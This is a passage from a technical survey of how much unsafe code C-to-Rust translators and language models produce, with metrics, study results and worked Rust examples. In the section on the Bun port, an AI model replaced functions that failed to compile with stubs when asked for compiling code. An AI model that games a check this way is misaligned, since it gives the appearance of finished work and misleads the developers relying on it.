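### One function scored by every measure

The array function from the earlier examples shows how far the measures disagree. With its index corrected, it returns the last element of an array that is not empty. The first version is close to what C2Rust would write, tidied up for the 2024 edition:

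```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn last(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *a.add(n - 1) }
}
```

Call this the raw version. The relabelled version declares the function safe and keeps the same operations inside it. It also drops the C interface:

```rust
pub fn last(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *a.add(n - 1) }
}
```

The wrapped version is the earlier library example, repeated here for the count:

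```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn last(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let items = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(a, n) };
    last_item(items)
}

fn last_item(items: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    items[items.len() - 1]
}
```

In the scores below, all lines and calls in the body of an unsafe function count as unsafe, and the totals exclude blank lines. SAFE% and RUST% use the raw version as the baseline. The operation count covers only function bodies, so it excludes the attribute.

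| Measure | Raw | Relabelled | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsafe` keywords, 2024 edition | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| `unsafe` keywords needed in earlier editions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains unsafe code (unsafe rate) | yes | yes | yes |
| Raw pointer declarations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw pointer dereferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe lines | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe line rate | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| Unsafe calls | 1 | 1 | 2 |
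| Unsafe casts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAFE% (higher is better) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| RUST% (higher is better) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Operations that need an unsafe context | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The relabelled version scores best on the keyword count and gets a perfect SAFE%, but it is the worst of the three. It performs the same two unchecked operations as the raw version, a call to `add` and a dereference. It is also unsound, like the earlier `read` function, because safe code can pass it a null pointer. Sartakov's process would have rejected it despite its score, because he also required buffers to be slices instead of raw pointers.

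Clippy, Rust's official tool for flagging suspicious code, reports this mistake as an error by default when the function is public. According to the Rust Project's *clippy_lints 0.0.212*, the check misses a function that passes its pointer to a private safe function, which then dereferences it. Under the TRACTOR rubric for manual review, a translation with an unresolved Clippy error of this kind can score at most 2 out of 5 for error handling and unsafe code.

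The wrapped version does best on dereferences, RUST% and the operation count. Its RUST% assumes that `from_raw_parts` is not a deep unsafe operation, since Sartakov's examples do not include it. If that call counted, the score would be zero. The wrapped version has the most unsafe lines and calls because its unsafe function contains an extra line that calls the safe function. The compiler-based tool does not count that call because it needs no unsafe context.

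The line rates depend on the size of the example. If the function needed another hundred lines, the wrapped version could put them all in the safe function, and its unsafe line rate would fall below 2%. Adding the same lines to the raw version would raise its rate to 97%.

### Whether the unsafe code was necessary

None of these measures separates avoidable unsafe code from the rest. Okhravi and colleagues say their tool can count the operations that need an unsafe context but cannot determine whether the program needed those operations. Even an executable, which has no C interface to preserve, may have reasonable uses of `unsafe` that the tool cannot distinguish from careless ones.

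Wrappers are hard to judge for the same reason. A wrapper might just convert C's types and call a safe function, or it might do the function's work itself. Okhravi and colleagues found no way to automate that distinction. In at least one case, a TRACTOR team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that reimplemented the whole function instead of calling it.

In the array example, adding the safe `last_item` to the unchanged raw version gives a program of seven lines, one of them unsafe. Its unsafe line rate is 14%, lower than that of any version in the table, though its behaviour is the same. The operation count stays at two, but it does not show that the safe function is unused. The compiler normally warns about unused private functions, although the instruction at the top of C2Rust's greeting program turns that warning off. A person reading the code would notice the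 unused function, and the TRACTOR evaluators plan to publish descriptions of the unsafe code they found alongside their raw counts.

### Reading a published figure

Four questions help to interpret a percentage or compare two of them.

- **What is the denominator?** It may be samples, lines, or the unsafe constructs in an earlier version, and it may cover only part of a program. C2SaferRust reduced unsafe lines by an average of 24% across seven whole programs, but by 14% in the functions that the tests run.

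- **Is the baseline C2Rust output or human code?** Almost everything C2Rust writes is unsafe, so a large reduction can leave a great deal behind. The full ENCRUST system roughly halved the unsafe lines in the same seven programs, and more than 25,000 remained. A comparison with handwritten Rust would show how much of that a skilled developer would also have kept. Nitin and colleagues chose these programs partly because volunteers are already rewriting them in Rust by hand.

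- **Does the figure include translations that fail to compile?** In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, one model translated 107 functions from the Linux kernel. About 47% of the results contained unsafe code, but only about 10% compiled, so most of the unsafe samples were not working Rust. The opposite error is also possible, because a broken translation with no `unsafe` in it counts as safe. Missing code causes a similar problem. EvoC2Rust, a rival system that *ENCRUST* tested, leaves out any function it fails to translate, which would have lowered its unsafe counts. The researchers filled the gaps with C2Rust's versions before counting.

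- **Does it count boundary wrappers and dependencies?** A library that keeps its C interface cannot reach zero if the count includes its wrappers. Unsafe code can also sit in other libraries that the translation uses. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, a post about the company's work in the programme, limits its promise of memory safety to Rust code that compiles and avoids `unsafe` in all its dependencies as well.

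## How much unsafe code language models write

Language models rarely write unsafe Rust when they translate short, self-contained C programs, but they use it far more often when they translate operating system code. In the clearest comparison, one small model's unsafe rate was 3% on programming-contest solutions and 47% on functions from the Linux kernel. For whole projects, published figures for unsafe code range from zero to about a third of all lines, depending heavily on whether the translation has to work with existing C code.

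### Contest programs and kernel functions

The 3% and 47% figures come from *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a translation system called TRAVEL and compares it with models used on their own. In the simplest comparison, the model received the C code and the instruction "Translate the following C code to Rust", which did not mention `unsafe`.

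The researchers first tested ten models on 515 programs from xCodeEval, a collection of solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Every model wrote unsafe code in less than 6% of its translations. The rate was 5.83% (30 programs) for GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, and 3.11% (16 programs) for both Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024. The smallest model, the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had the lowest rate, 0.19% (one program). The researchers list no special method for the seven larger models, which presumably received the same plain instruction.

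That model also translated poorly. Only 36% of its translations compiled and 18% gave the right outputs, compared with 99% and 96% for GPT-5.4-mini. The unsafe rate did not fall as OpenAI's models improved. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the right outputs for 70% of the programs and had an unsafe rate of 5.05%. The newer model's rate of 5.83% is a difference of four programs, which is too few to show that it is worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

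When GPT-5.4-mini wrote unsafe code, it seems to have written a lot. Its unsafe line rate was 2.75%. If that is an average over all 515 programs, then nearly half the lines in the 30 programs with unsafe code were unsafe. The researchers did not break these lines down by cause. Global arrays are a likely cause, because contest programmers often declare their arrays outside any function, and a literal translation makes them mutable statics.

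The researchers then tested the models on 100 C functions from Huawei's products and 107 from the Linux kernel. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote unsafe code in 25% of the Huawei functions and 46.73% of the kernel functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's rate was 0.19% on the contest programs, 22% on the Huawei functions and 28% on the kernel functions. The rates for CodeGemma-7B, a 2024 model from Google, were 3.5%, 12% and 16%. All three models had their lowest rate on the contest programs and their highest on the kernel functions.

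A contest program typically reads some numbers, computes an answer and prints it. Many of its pointers are only addresses that it hands to C's input function, `scanf`, and they disappear when the Rust version reads its input in the usual Rust way. A kernel function often receives pointers to data that many other functions share. This function, written in the style of the kernel's linked lists, removes an entry from a list:

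```c
void unlink_node(struct node *n) {
    n->prev->next = n->next;
    n->next->prev = n->prev;
}
```

As with the linked lists discussed earlier, a safe version needs changes outside the function. The easy translation keeps the pointers:

```rust
unsafe fn unlink_node(n: *mut Node) {
    unsafe {
        (*(*n).prev).next = (*n).next;
        (*(*n).next).prev = (*n).prev;
    }
}
```

The kernel functions average 4.45 pointer dereferences each, about twice the Huawei functions' 2.22. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's unsafe rate was also nearly twice as high on the kernel functions, but the other two models' rates were only about 30% higher, so the number of dereferences cannot fully explain the increase.

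Only 20% of the 7B model's translations compiled for the Huawei functions, and only 10% for the kernel functions. The researchers had no tests for either set, so they could not check whether the translations that compiled worked. They also did not run the GPT or Claude models on this code, so the 47% figure comes only from the first drafts of a small 2024 model. It is good evidence that the kind of C code affects how much unsafe code a model writes, but it does not indicate how much a 2026 model would write for the kernel.

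Adding a worked example to the prompt, the most similar translation from a collection, had mixed effects on the 7B model's unsafe rate. The rate fell from 3.11% to 0.58% on the contest programs and from 47% to 36% on the kernel functions, but rose from 25% to 38% on the Huawei functions. The share of Huawei functions that compiled also rose, from 20% to 36%, and some of the extra unsafe code may have made them compile.

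### Modules that have to work with C

In *His2Trans*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated ten modules of OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system whose developers have already moved some parts from C to Rust. The modules are 161 to 3,544 lines long and do jobs such as managing services, passing messages between processes and supporting device drivers. Each translated module must still work with the C code around it.

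Their system, also called His2Trans, first collects earlier translations from the project's history. These show, for example, which Rust wrapper replaced a given C function. The system then sets the files, types and function signatures of the new Rust module. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, writes the function bodies with relevant examples in its prompt, and an agent revises the assembled module. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed each module's own history from the examples. Functions that C code calls may keep their raw pointers on purpose.

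The unsafe ratio, which is the share of Rust lines inside unsafe constructs or directly associated with them, averaged 16.35% over the ten modules, and 94.92% of tests passed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the same modules, along with the tests and an empty directory for the Rust code. Its output had an unsafe ratio of 33.67% and passed 80.08% of the tests. C2Rust's output was 58.11% unsafe and passed 67.5%. C2SaferRust's output was only 27.63% unsafe but passed just 40.92%. EvoC2Rust had the lowest unsafe ratio, 1.16%, but none of its modules compiled.

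Some of Claude Code's failures came from rewriting things that the rest of the operating system depends on. One module packs device information into a message buffer that belongs to a C library. Claude Code wrote its own buffer in ordinary Rust, and the module failed 3 of its 15 tests. His2Trans kept the calls to the library and passed all 15. Despite using its own buffer, Claude Code's version had more unsafe code (41% of lines, compared with 8% for His2Trans). In Claude Code's translation of another module, a function that should notify a client of a change in status reported success without sending anything, and the module failed all four of its tests.

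The unsafe ratio also depends on when it is measured. His2Trans's first drafts were 15.95% unsafe but passed only 39.29% of the tests. Repairing each function with the compiler's error messages raised the pass rate to 94.92% and the unsafe ratio to 22.52%, because the repairs often used low-level code. The final revision lowered the ratio to 16.35% without changing the pass rate. A translator that stops at the first draft can therefore have a lower unsafe ratio than one that goes on to make the program work.

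Wang and colleagues also tested translation on eight small open-source projects of between 15 and 844 lines. The translations by His2Trans, Claude Code and C2Rust passed every test. On average, 42.88% of C2Rust's output was unsafe, compared with 8.59% of His2Trans's and 4.04% of Claude Code's. All of Claude Code's unsafe code was in its translation of `avl`, a library for balanced search trees, where 32% of the lines were unsafe.

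Wang and colleagues attribute the low figure to Claude Code being free to design its own interfaces instead of keeping the C ones. But their instructions also allowed this on OpenHarmony, where its average was 34%. The surrounding code probably accounts for much of the difference. The OpenHarmony modules call C services, and their tests link to the translation as a library, so a translation has to work with C to pass the tests, even when the instructions don't require it.

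Claude Code's freedom in translating also allowed errors. In one of the small projects, a C function hashes a string up to the first zero byte, which marks the end of a C string. Claude Code's version accepts any sequence of bytes and hashes all of it, including whatever comes after a zero. The available tests missed the change because they cannot call this function directly. His2Trans used Rust's type for C strings, `CStr`, which ends at the first zero byte, as in C.

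### Programs that only have to keep their input and output

Some recent systems write no unsafe code on programs whose internals they can redesign. *SpeC2Rust* (Yao, Guan et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate eight C projects of 418 to 49,757 lines. The system first writes documents describing what each part of the C program does and how the Rust version should be organised. The model translates mainly from these documents, consulting the C code when needed, and then repairs the result using compiler errors and failed tests. All eight translations compiled and passed their tests, and none contained unsafe lines or raw pointers. The largest program, `cflow`, took 65 rounds of repair and cost $36.50 in model fees.

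On the same projects, between 51% and 92% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe. C2SaferRust, which rewrites that output piece by piece, left between 9% and 90% of lines unsafe. SmartC2Rust, another system based on language models, completed five of the eight projects with one unsafe line in total. SpeC2Rust's method is therefore not the only one that can bring the share of unsafe lines close to zero.

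The tests are shell scripts that run the finished program, so the Rust version does not have to keep any of the C functions. Some of the scripts are very short. Those for `pwd` and `c4`, a small C compiler, have two test cases each.

Such tests can miss lost functionality, as they did in SmartC2Rust's version of `pwd`. If the operating system's usual function for finding the current directory fails, the C program finds the path by climbing the directory tree and identifying each directory by its device and file numbers. SmartC2Rust replaced all of this with one call to Rust's standard library. The result has no unsafe code and passes both tests, but it lacks the fallback. SpeC2Rust's version keeps the fallback, also without unsafe code.

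*Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no unsafe code with an older model, GPT-4o. The paper's system, PtrTrans, analyses the whole C project before translating any of it. It records facts that C types leave out, such as ownership, for the pointers in function signatures and data structures. The model receives the relevant facts with each function, along with rules forbidding unsafe blocks and raw pointers.

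Cargo-geiger, a tool that counts unsafe functions and expressions, found 85 in PtrTrans's translations of 16 projects of up to 14,829 lines. Twelve of the translated projects had none. For the same projects, it found 141,866 in the output of Crown, the rule-based tool that infers ownership, and 134,185 in the output of PR2, which uses a language model to rewrite raw pointers in C2Rust's output.

Yuan and colleagues ran both PR2 and PtrTrans with GPT-4o. On the same C projects, PR2 left more than 1,500 times as much unsafe code by this count, so the model's ability can't explain the difference. PR2 starts from code that is already unsafe and changes only some of its pointers, while PtrTrans starts from the C code and prompts the model not to use `unsafe`.

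PtrTrans's count has a weakness, however, because functions that the model fails to translate add no unsafe code to it. If a function still does not compile after the model's five repair attempts, PtrTrans replaces its body with `unimplemented!()`, which panics when called. These stubs make up about 2% of functions on average in the ten smaller projects, but about 14% in the six larger ones. In `libzahl`, a library for very large integers, 30% of the functions are stubs and the unsafe count is zero. On average, 82% of functions in the smaller projects and 68% in the larger ones passed their tests.

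Some of the 85 remaining uses come from following the C code too closely. The compression program `bzip2` checks whether `malloc` returned a null pointer. To keep the check, the model called Rust's low-level allocation function, which needs an unsafe block. `Vec` has a safe method, `try_reserve`, that reports the same kind of failure, so the unsafe block was probably avoidable.

*ORBIT* (2026) reports similar results for a system in which several coding agents translate a project and one of them then removes unsafe operations. On 24 programs, most of them between 1,000 and 4,000 lines, an average of 0.06% of lines were unsafe when experts had written the Rust interfaces, and 0.11% when the system designed its own. In both cases, 22 of the 24 programs passed their tests. C2Rust's output averaged 69.6% unsafe lines on the 15 programs where it compiled.

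C2Rust translates C in much the same way each time, but the average unsafe share of its output was 43% on Wang and colleagues' small projects, 58% on their OpenHarmony modules and 70% in *ORBIT*. Within *ORBIT*, the share ranged from 20% for one program to 97% for another. Differences of ten or twenty points between translators in different studies may therefore come from the programs or the way of counting rather than the translators.

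### The TRACTOR teams

Results from DARPA's TRACTOR programme would allow a better comparison, because every team translates the same C code. Okhravi and colleagues describe the tests in their benchmark report but leave the teams' results to a separate publication by Lincoln Laboratory. According to *ORBIT*, the published evaluation covers correctness and safety but combines the six teams' results. It gives overall failure rates and the types of failure, but not which team failed on which program. Neither *ORBIT* nor the benchmark report gives an unsafe count for any team.

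Even a separate figure for each team would depend partly on how many of the test programs are libraries, because libraries cannot avoid unsafe code.

### Packages written by people

People who write Rust from scratch also use unsafe code, so expecting none in translated code holds it to a stricter standard than ordinary Rust. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (Akilesh, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found at least one unsafe block in 25–30% of the packages on crates.io, Rust's public package registry.

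Some of the translators can be compared by counting projects with unsafe code instead of lines. PtrTrans left unsafe code in 4 of its 16 projects. ORBIT left it in 5 of 24 programs with the experts' interfaces and 3 of 24 with its own. Claude Code left it in one of the eight small projects, and SpeC2Rust in none of its eight. His2Trans left some in all 18 of its projects and modules.

Several of these systems therefore match or beat the human figure, but the comparison is loose. Some packages on crates.io exist to wrap a C library or provide a low-level data structure so that other programs don't need their own unsafe code. Researchers also chose the C programs in these studies partly because their tools could build and test them.

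### The Bun port

The largest recent example of machine translation into Rust is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Until 2026, its developers wrote most of it in Zig. Like C, Zig leaves memory management to the programmer and has no `unsafe` keyword, so a translator faces some of the same difficulties, but Bun's figures do not measure C-to-Rust translation.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.) At peak, about 64 copies of the model worked in parallel, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. When Jarred first asked for code that compiled, the model replaced functions that had compiler errors with stubs, so he changed the instructions to stop this. The finished port passed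 Bun's whole test suite.

In July, roughly 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust, or about 3.5%, were inside unsafe blocks. Of those blocks, 78% were a single line, typically handling a pointer from C++ code or calling a C library. Jarred had chosen to follow the Zig code closely in the port and make it more like ordinary Rust later. He expects the unsafe share to fall, but not to zero, because Bun will keep using C and C++ libraries such as Safari's JavaScript engine.

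Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated a week after the port was completed, estimates that about 9,300 of the 13,365 unsafe blocks it counted (70%) could move to safe code. A replacement counts only if safe code could not use it to cause undefined behaviour in a release build, which excludes wrappers that merely hide the problem.

The estimate is rough because the audit examined individual blocks for only the four largest of its 15 patterns. For those, two AI classifiers judged each block separately, and a third step settled their disagreements. The audit also found functions declared safe that safe code could misuse. It recommends fixing these first, even though this would not change the number of unsafe blocks.

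Bun's audit also compares several JavaScript runtimes written in Rust. The ones closest to C or C++ code had the most unsafe code per thousand lines. A package that only connects Rust to a C++ engine had the most, and a runtime with its own Rust engine had the least. Claude Code's results on OpenHarmony and on the small open-source projects fit this pattern.

### Old and new models

All the translation studies here date from 2026, but some used models from 2024. Old and new models can be compared directly on the same C code only for the contest programs, where the unsafe rate hardly changed. The high figures for kernel and Huawei functions come entirely from small 2024 models. For whole projects, the method, the programs and the model all changed together, so the results do not show how much a newer model helps by itself.

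The table lists the main figures by the age of the model, followed by the Bun port and the human-written packages.

| Source and code | Model and date | Measure | Denominator | Unsafe code | Compiled or passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVEL study, contest programs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2024 | Unsafe rate | 515 programs | 3.11% | 68% compiled |
| TRAVEL study, Huawei functions | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2024 | Unsafe rate | 100 functions | 25% | 20% compiled |
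| TRAVEL study, Linux kernel functions | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2024 | Unsafe rate | 107 functions | 46.73% | 10% compiled |
| TRAVEL study, contest programs | GPT-4o, November 2024 | Unsafe rate | 515 programs | 5.05% | 94% compiled |
| Yuan and colleagues, PtrTrans on C projects | GPT-4o, 2024 | Unsafe functions and expressions | None (total for 16 projects) | 85 | 82% of functions passed in smaller projects, 68% in larger ones |
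| TRAVEL study, contest programs | Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Unsafe rate | 515 programs | 3.11% | 95% compiled |
| TRAVEL study, contest programs | GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | Unsafe rate | 515 programs | 5.83% | 99% compiled |
| Wang and colleagues, His2Trans on OpenHarmony | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Unsafe lines | All lines, averaged over 10 modules | 16.35% | 95% of tests passed |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Code on OpenHarmony | Model not named, 2026 study | Unsafe lines | All lines, averaged over 10 modules | 33.67% | 80% of tests passed |
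| Wang and colleagues, Claude Code on small projects | Model not named, 2026 study | Unsafe lines | All lines, averaged over 8 projects | 4.04% | All tests passed |
| Yao and colleagues, SpeC2Rust on C projects | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Unsafe lines | All lines in each of 8 projects | 0% | All tests passed |
| Jarred, Bun, translated from Zig | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release), May 2026 | Lines in unsafe blocks | About 780,000 lines | About 4% | All tests passed |
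| Akilesh and colleagues, human-written packages | None | Packages with an unsafe block | Packages on crates.io | 25–30% | Not applicable |

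## Rewriting an unsafe translation step by step

C2SaferRust and PR2, which left far more unsafe code than newer systems in the comparisons above, use a language model to rewrite C2Rust's translation of the C code piece by piece. The advantage is that the Rust program works before the model changes anything, and the tool can test it again after every change. ENCRUST and Sartakov's port of iodine use the same approach.

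These systems differ mainly in how they deal with a function's callers, which normally have to change whenever its signature does.

### The case for small steps

Sartakov argues that translating C directly into good Rust combines two hard jobs. The model has to work out what is only implicit in the C code, such as which length belongs to which buffer, and also write the result in another language. If C2Rust changes the language first, the model only has to improve Rust code that already behaves correctly. Sartakov calls this verified refactoring, in which the model reorganises a program while tests check that its behaviour stays the same.

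Hong and Ryu propose rewriting C2Rust's output in separate passes, each replacing one unsafe feature or one C habit. They compare this to a compiler, which optimises a program in many passes that each do one thing. Decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like C, also recover loops, functions and types in separate passes. The passes Hong and Ryu describe use program analysis, but a language model can also carry out such passes.

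ENCRUST requires the whole program to compile and pass all its tests after every step. Functions that the model hasn't reached yet still call the ones it has replaced and pass them raw pointers, so the old and new code must work together throughout. Before each change, the system saves a copy of the source file. If the change keeps failing, the system restores the copy and moves on, so a bad translation affects only one function. On the benchmarks in *ENCRUST*, EvoC2Rust, which translates whole projects directly from C, produced no program that compiled.

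Small steps also make mistakes easier to find. If a program compiled before the model changed one function, any new error almost certainly comes from that change.

### One function at a time

C2SaferRust first analyses C2Rust's output to find out which functions call each other and how data moves between them. It cuts the program into slices of roughly one function each and puts them in an order that respects these dependencies. For each slice, it then does the following:

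1. It gives the model the code, with facts about the surrounding calls and data.
2. It puts the model's safer version into the program in place of the old code.
3. It compiles the whole program and runs end-to-end tests, which check the finished program's output.
4. If compilation or a test fails, it returns the errors to the model for another attempt. After too many failures, the old unsafe code stays.

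Nitin and colleagues tested C2SaferRust on seven programs from GNU Coreutils, the standard command-line utilities, with 63 test scripts in total. The programs range from 5,859 to 14,423 lines of C. With GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, the system reduced unsafe lines from 50,668 to 38,947 and raw pointer dereferences from 3,471 to 2,716. All the tests still passed. For about a third of the functions, the system never produced a new version that compiled.

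One likely reason is that if the model changes a function's signature, every call to that function has to change in the same step. *ENCRUST* identifies this as the method's main weakness on large programs.

### One pointer at a time

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust*, avoid the problem by never changing a function's signature. Their tool, PR2, works on local raw pointers, the ones a function declares for its own use. For each pointer, it asks the model whether the pointer owns its memory, whether it points to a single value or an array, and whether the function writes through it or only reads. The answers lead through a decision tree to one of six Rust types.

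| Owns its memory | Points to | Access | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Single value | Any | `Option<Box<T>>` |
| Yes | Array | Any | `Vec<T>` |
| No | Single value | Read only | `Option<&T>` |
| No | Single value | Write | `Option<&mut T>` |
| No | Array | Read only | `&[T]` |
| No | Array | Write | `&mut [T]` |

The model then rewrites the pointer's declaration and every statement that uses it. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a function that reads a number from text uses a pointer `q` to skip leading blanks. Because `q` doesn't own the text, moves through an array and only reads, the model replaces it with a slice and uses an iterator to skip the blanks. But the function still receives the text as a raw pointer, so it has to build the slice with an unsafe call to `from_raw_parts`.

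If the new code fails to compile or fails a test, PR2 compares the function before and after the rewrite and shows the model the changed lines with the error message. In one case, a test panicked because the program wrote to index 14 of a `Vec` with 14 elements. The C code had added a character at the end of a buffer. The model replaced the assignment with `push`, which makes a `Vec` longer. After five failed repairs, PR2 leaves the pointer raw.

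Gao and colleagues ran PR2 with GPT-4o-mini on 28 C projects of 437 to about 136,000 lines. PR2 removed 2,255 local raw pointers, or 18.57% on average. The 13% quoted earlier comes from an earlier version of the paper. Laertes, the rule-based tool, removed 506 raw pointers from the same projects, and the two tools mostly removed different ones. PR2 took about five hours per project and cost $1.13 per project in model fees, while Laertes took about two minutes per project.

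The decision tree made a large difference. When the researchers let the model pick one of the six types without answering the questions, it removed only 1,208 pointers. When they kept the tree but stopped highlighting the changed lines during repair, the model removed 1,580.

PR2 also removes more pointers with a better model. On the ten lowest-numbered projects in the benchmark, it removed 131 with GPT-4o-mini, 193 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 203 with DeepSeek-V3.2. This increase of about 50% suggests that the published averages understate what the method could do today. A stronger model still can't remove the raw pointers in function signatures, because PR2 never changes them.

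### A wrapper for every function

ENCRUST changes function signatures without changing the callers. It replaces each unsafe function with a safe function and a wrapper. The safe function contains the logic and takes ordinary Rust types. The wrapper keeps the old name and raw-pointer signature, so existing callers can still use it. It converts the arguments and calls the safe function. The model can therefore rewrite the function's logic without having to accommodate every caller.

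The system starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers, so that the model has the safe signatures of everything a function calls. It allows five attempts per function.

Data structures need similar treatment, because changing the type of one field would break all the code that uses the struct. ENCRUST leaves the C-style struct in place and adds a safe version beside it, with functions to convert between them. The conversion has to copy the data. If it took ownership of a string instead, Rust would free the string at the end of the safe function, while an untranslated function might still hold a pointer to it. This would create a use-after-free that the C program never had. The prompt explains this rule with counterexamples, but only the tests enforce it, so a violation can go undetected in code that no test runs.

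Once the model has processed all the functions, a program that doesn't use a language model tries to remove the wrappers. It copies each wrapper's conversions into the places that call it, deletes the wrapper, and then compiles and tests the code again. If compilation or a test fails, the program restores the wrapper.

This check would miss one kind of failure. C programs sometimes store a function's address as an untyped pointer and call the function through it later. If the function's signature has since changed, the program still compiles, but the call passes arguments of the wrong types, which is undefined behaviour. ENCRUST searches the source for these pointer casts and leaves the affected wrappers for a later stage.

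### Following one function through ENCRUST

The Coreutils programs put quotation marks around file names in their messages, and a function called `gettext_quote` chooses marks that suit the user's language. In a simplified form of the example in *ENCRUST*, C2Rust's version takes and returns raw pointers:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn gettext_quote(
    msgid: *const c_char,
    style: quoting_style,
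) -> *const c_char { /* the whole function */ }
```

The argument `msgid` is a C string containing the default mark. The model splits the function in two:

```rust
fn gettext_quote_safe(
    msgid: &CStr,
    style: quoting_style,
) -> *const c_char { /* the whole function */ }

unsafe extern "C" fn gettext_quote(
    msgid: *const c_char,
    style: quoting_style,
) -> *const c_char {
    let msgid = CStr::from_ptr(msgid);
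    gettext_quote_safe(msgid, style)
}
```

The unsafe call to `from_ptr` creates a `CStr`, Rust's C string type, from the raw pointer, on the assumption that the pointer is valid and the string ends in a zero byte. The function's two callers don't change. This is how one of them asks for the closing mark:

```rust
right_quote = gettext_quote(b"'\0".as_ptr().cast(), style);
```

ENCRUST compiles the program and runs its tests. If they pass, the pair stays in place, and the system moves on to other functions.

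Later, the wrapper-removal program finds the line in the wrapper that converts `msgid`. It deletes the wrapper, gives the safe function the original name, and adds the conversion to both calls:

```rust
pub fn gettext_quote(
    msgid: &CStr,
    style: quoting_style,
) -> *const c_char { /* the whole function */ }

right_quote = gettext_quote(
    unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(b"'\0".as_ptr().cast()) },
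    style);
```

The function now has a safe signature, and the compiler checks its body by the ordinary rules. But the program has two unsafe conversions where the wrapper had one, because each call needs its own. In current Rust, a programmer could avoid both by replacing each argument with a literal such as `c"'"`, which is already a `CStr`. The removal program doesn't make such replacements because it only moves conversions that the model has already written.

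The return value is also still a raw pointer, so any code that reads the quotation mark through it needs an unsafe context. To fix this, the model would have to change the return type, the variables that store the result, and the code that uses those variables.

### An agent for what is left

In the second phase of ENCRUST, an agent (a language model that can use tools repeatedly) handles work that doesn't fit inside one function. It searches and edits the whole program, with up to 40 rounds per task. Its tasks include failed functions and structs, the wrappers that the removal program skipped, and mutable globals.

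For each global, the agent lists every place that reads or writes it, then chooses the simplest safe replacement. A value that never changes becomes a constant. A value that the program sets once goes into a `OnceLock`, which prevents a second write. Other numbers become atomics, and more complex data goes behind a `Mutex`.

Signal handlers are an exception. The operating system can interrupt a program at any moment to run one, and if the program is holding a lock that the handler needs, the handler will wait forever. For globals that a handler might access, the agent may therefore use only constants, fixed values or atomics. In *ENCRUST*'s example, a counter of printed lines becomes an atomic integer for this reason.

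The agent can't declare a task finished by itself. The system builds the program, runs all the tests, and accepts the change only if every test that passed before the second phase still passes. Otherwise the agent has to keep working, and if it runs out of rounds, the system restores the earlier version.

*ENCRUST* tests the system on the seven Coreutils programs and eight programs and libraries from the Laertes benchmark, which together contain 197,706 lines of C. The Laertes programs came without tests. The researchers generated inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that keeps varying its inputs to reach new parts of a program, and kept 1,000 for each library on which the C version gave a stable result. The model was GPT-4o throughout. These are the totals for all 15 programs:

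| Measure | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | ENCRUST | Reduction by ENCRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pointer declarations | 4,563 | 3,405 | 2,910 | 36% |
| Raw pointer dereferences | 17,648 | 12,296 | 6,218 | 65% |
| Unsafe lines | 138,169 | 106,159 | 85,914 | 38% |
| Unsafe casts | 78,299 | 57,327 | 40,667 | 48% |
| Unsafe calls | 25,627 | 22,452 | 21,818 | 15% |

The first phase accounts for about four fifths of the reduction in unsafe lines, and the agent accounts for the rest. Results vary widely between programs. In `bzip2`, unsafe lines fell from 9,304 to 1,907, but in `urlparser` they fell only from 1,627 to 1,591. The researchers attribute the small drop in `urlparser` to function pointers and pointers to pointers, which the wrappers handle badly.

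ENCRUST beats C2SaferRust on every total, although C2SaferRust left fewer unsafe lines in three of the 15 programs. The difference on Coreutils may also be partly due to a difference in language models. *ENCRUST* describes a new run of C2SaferRust with GPT-4o, but its Coreutils figures are identical to those Nitin and colleagues published for GPT-4o-mini.

Every test passed for both systems, but the tests run only 945 of the 2,366 functions in the 15 programs. For the other functions, the main check at each step is that the program still compiles. An example in *ENCRUST* shows how a mistake could go undetected. Its safe function counts the quotation marks in a string, but first converts the string to UTF-8 and substitutes an empty string if the conversion fails. A string with three quotation marks and one invalid byte would give a count of zero, and only a test with that kind of string would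 detect the error.

### The Ship-of-Theseus port

Sartakov went further with a single program, iodine, porting about 12,500 lines of C to 10,300 lines of Rust one function at a time. A person chose the order of work and set the overall design. The model wrote each new function, which had to pass two checks.

At the first check, the program had to compile and meet five rules, which the build enforced as errors:

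- no function has an unsafe signature
- functions receive buffers as slices
- there are no mutable statics
- only functions that C code calls use the C ABI
- Rust's own string and memory functions replace those of the C library.

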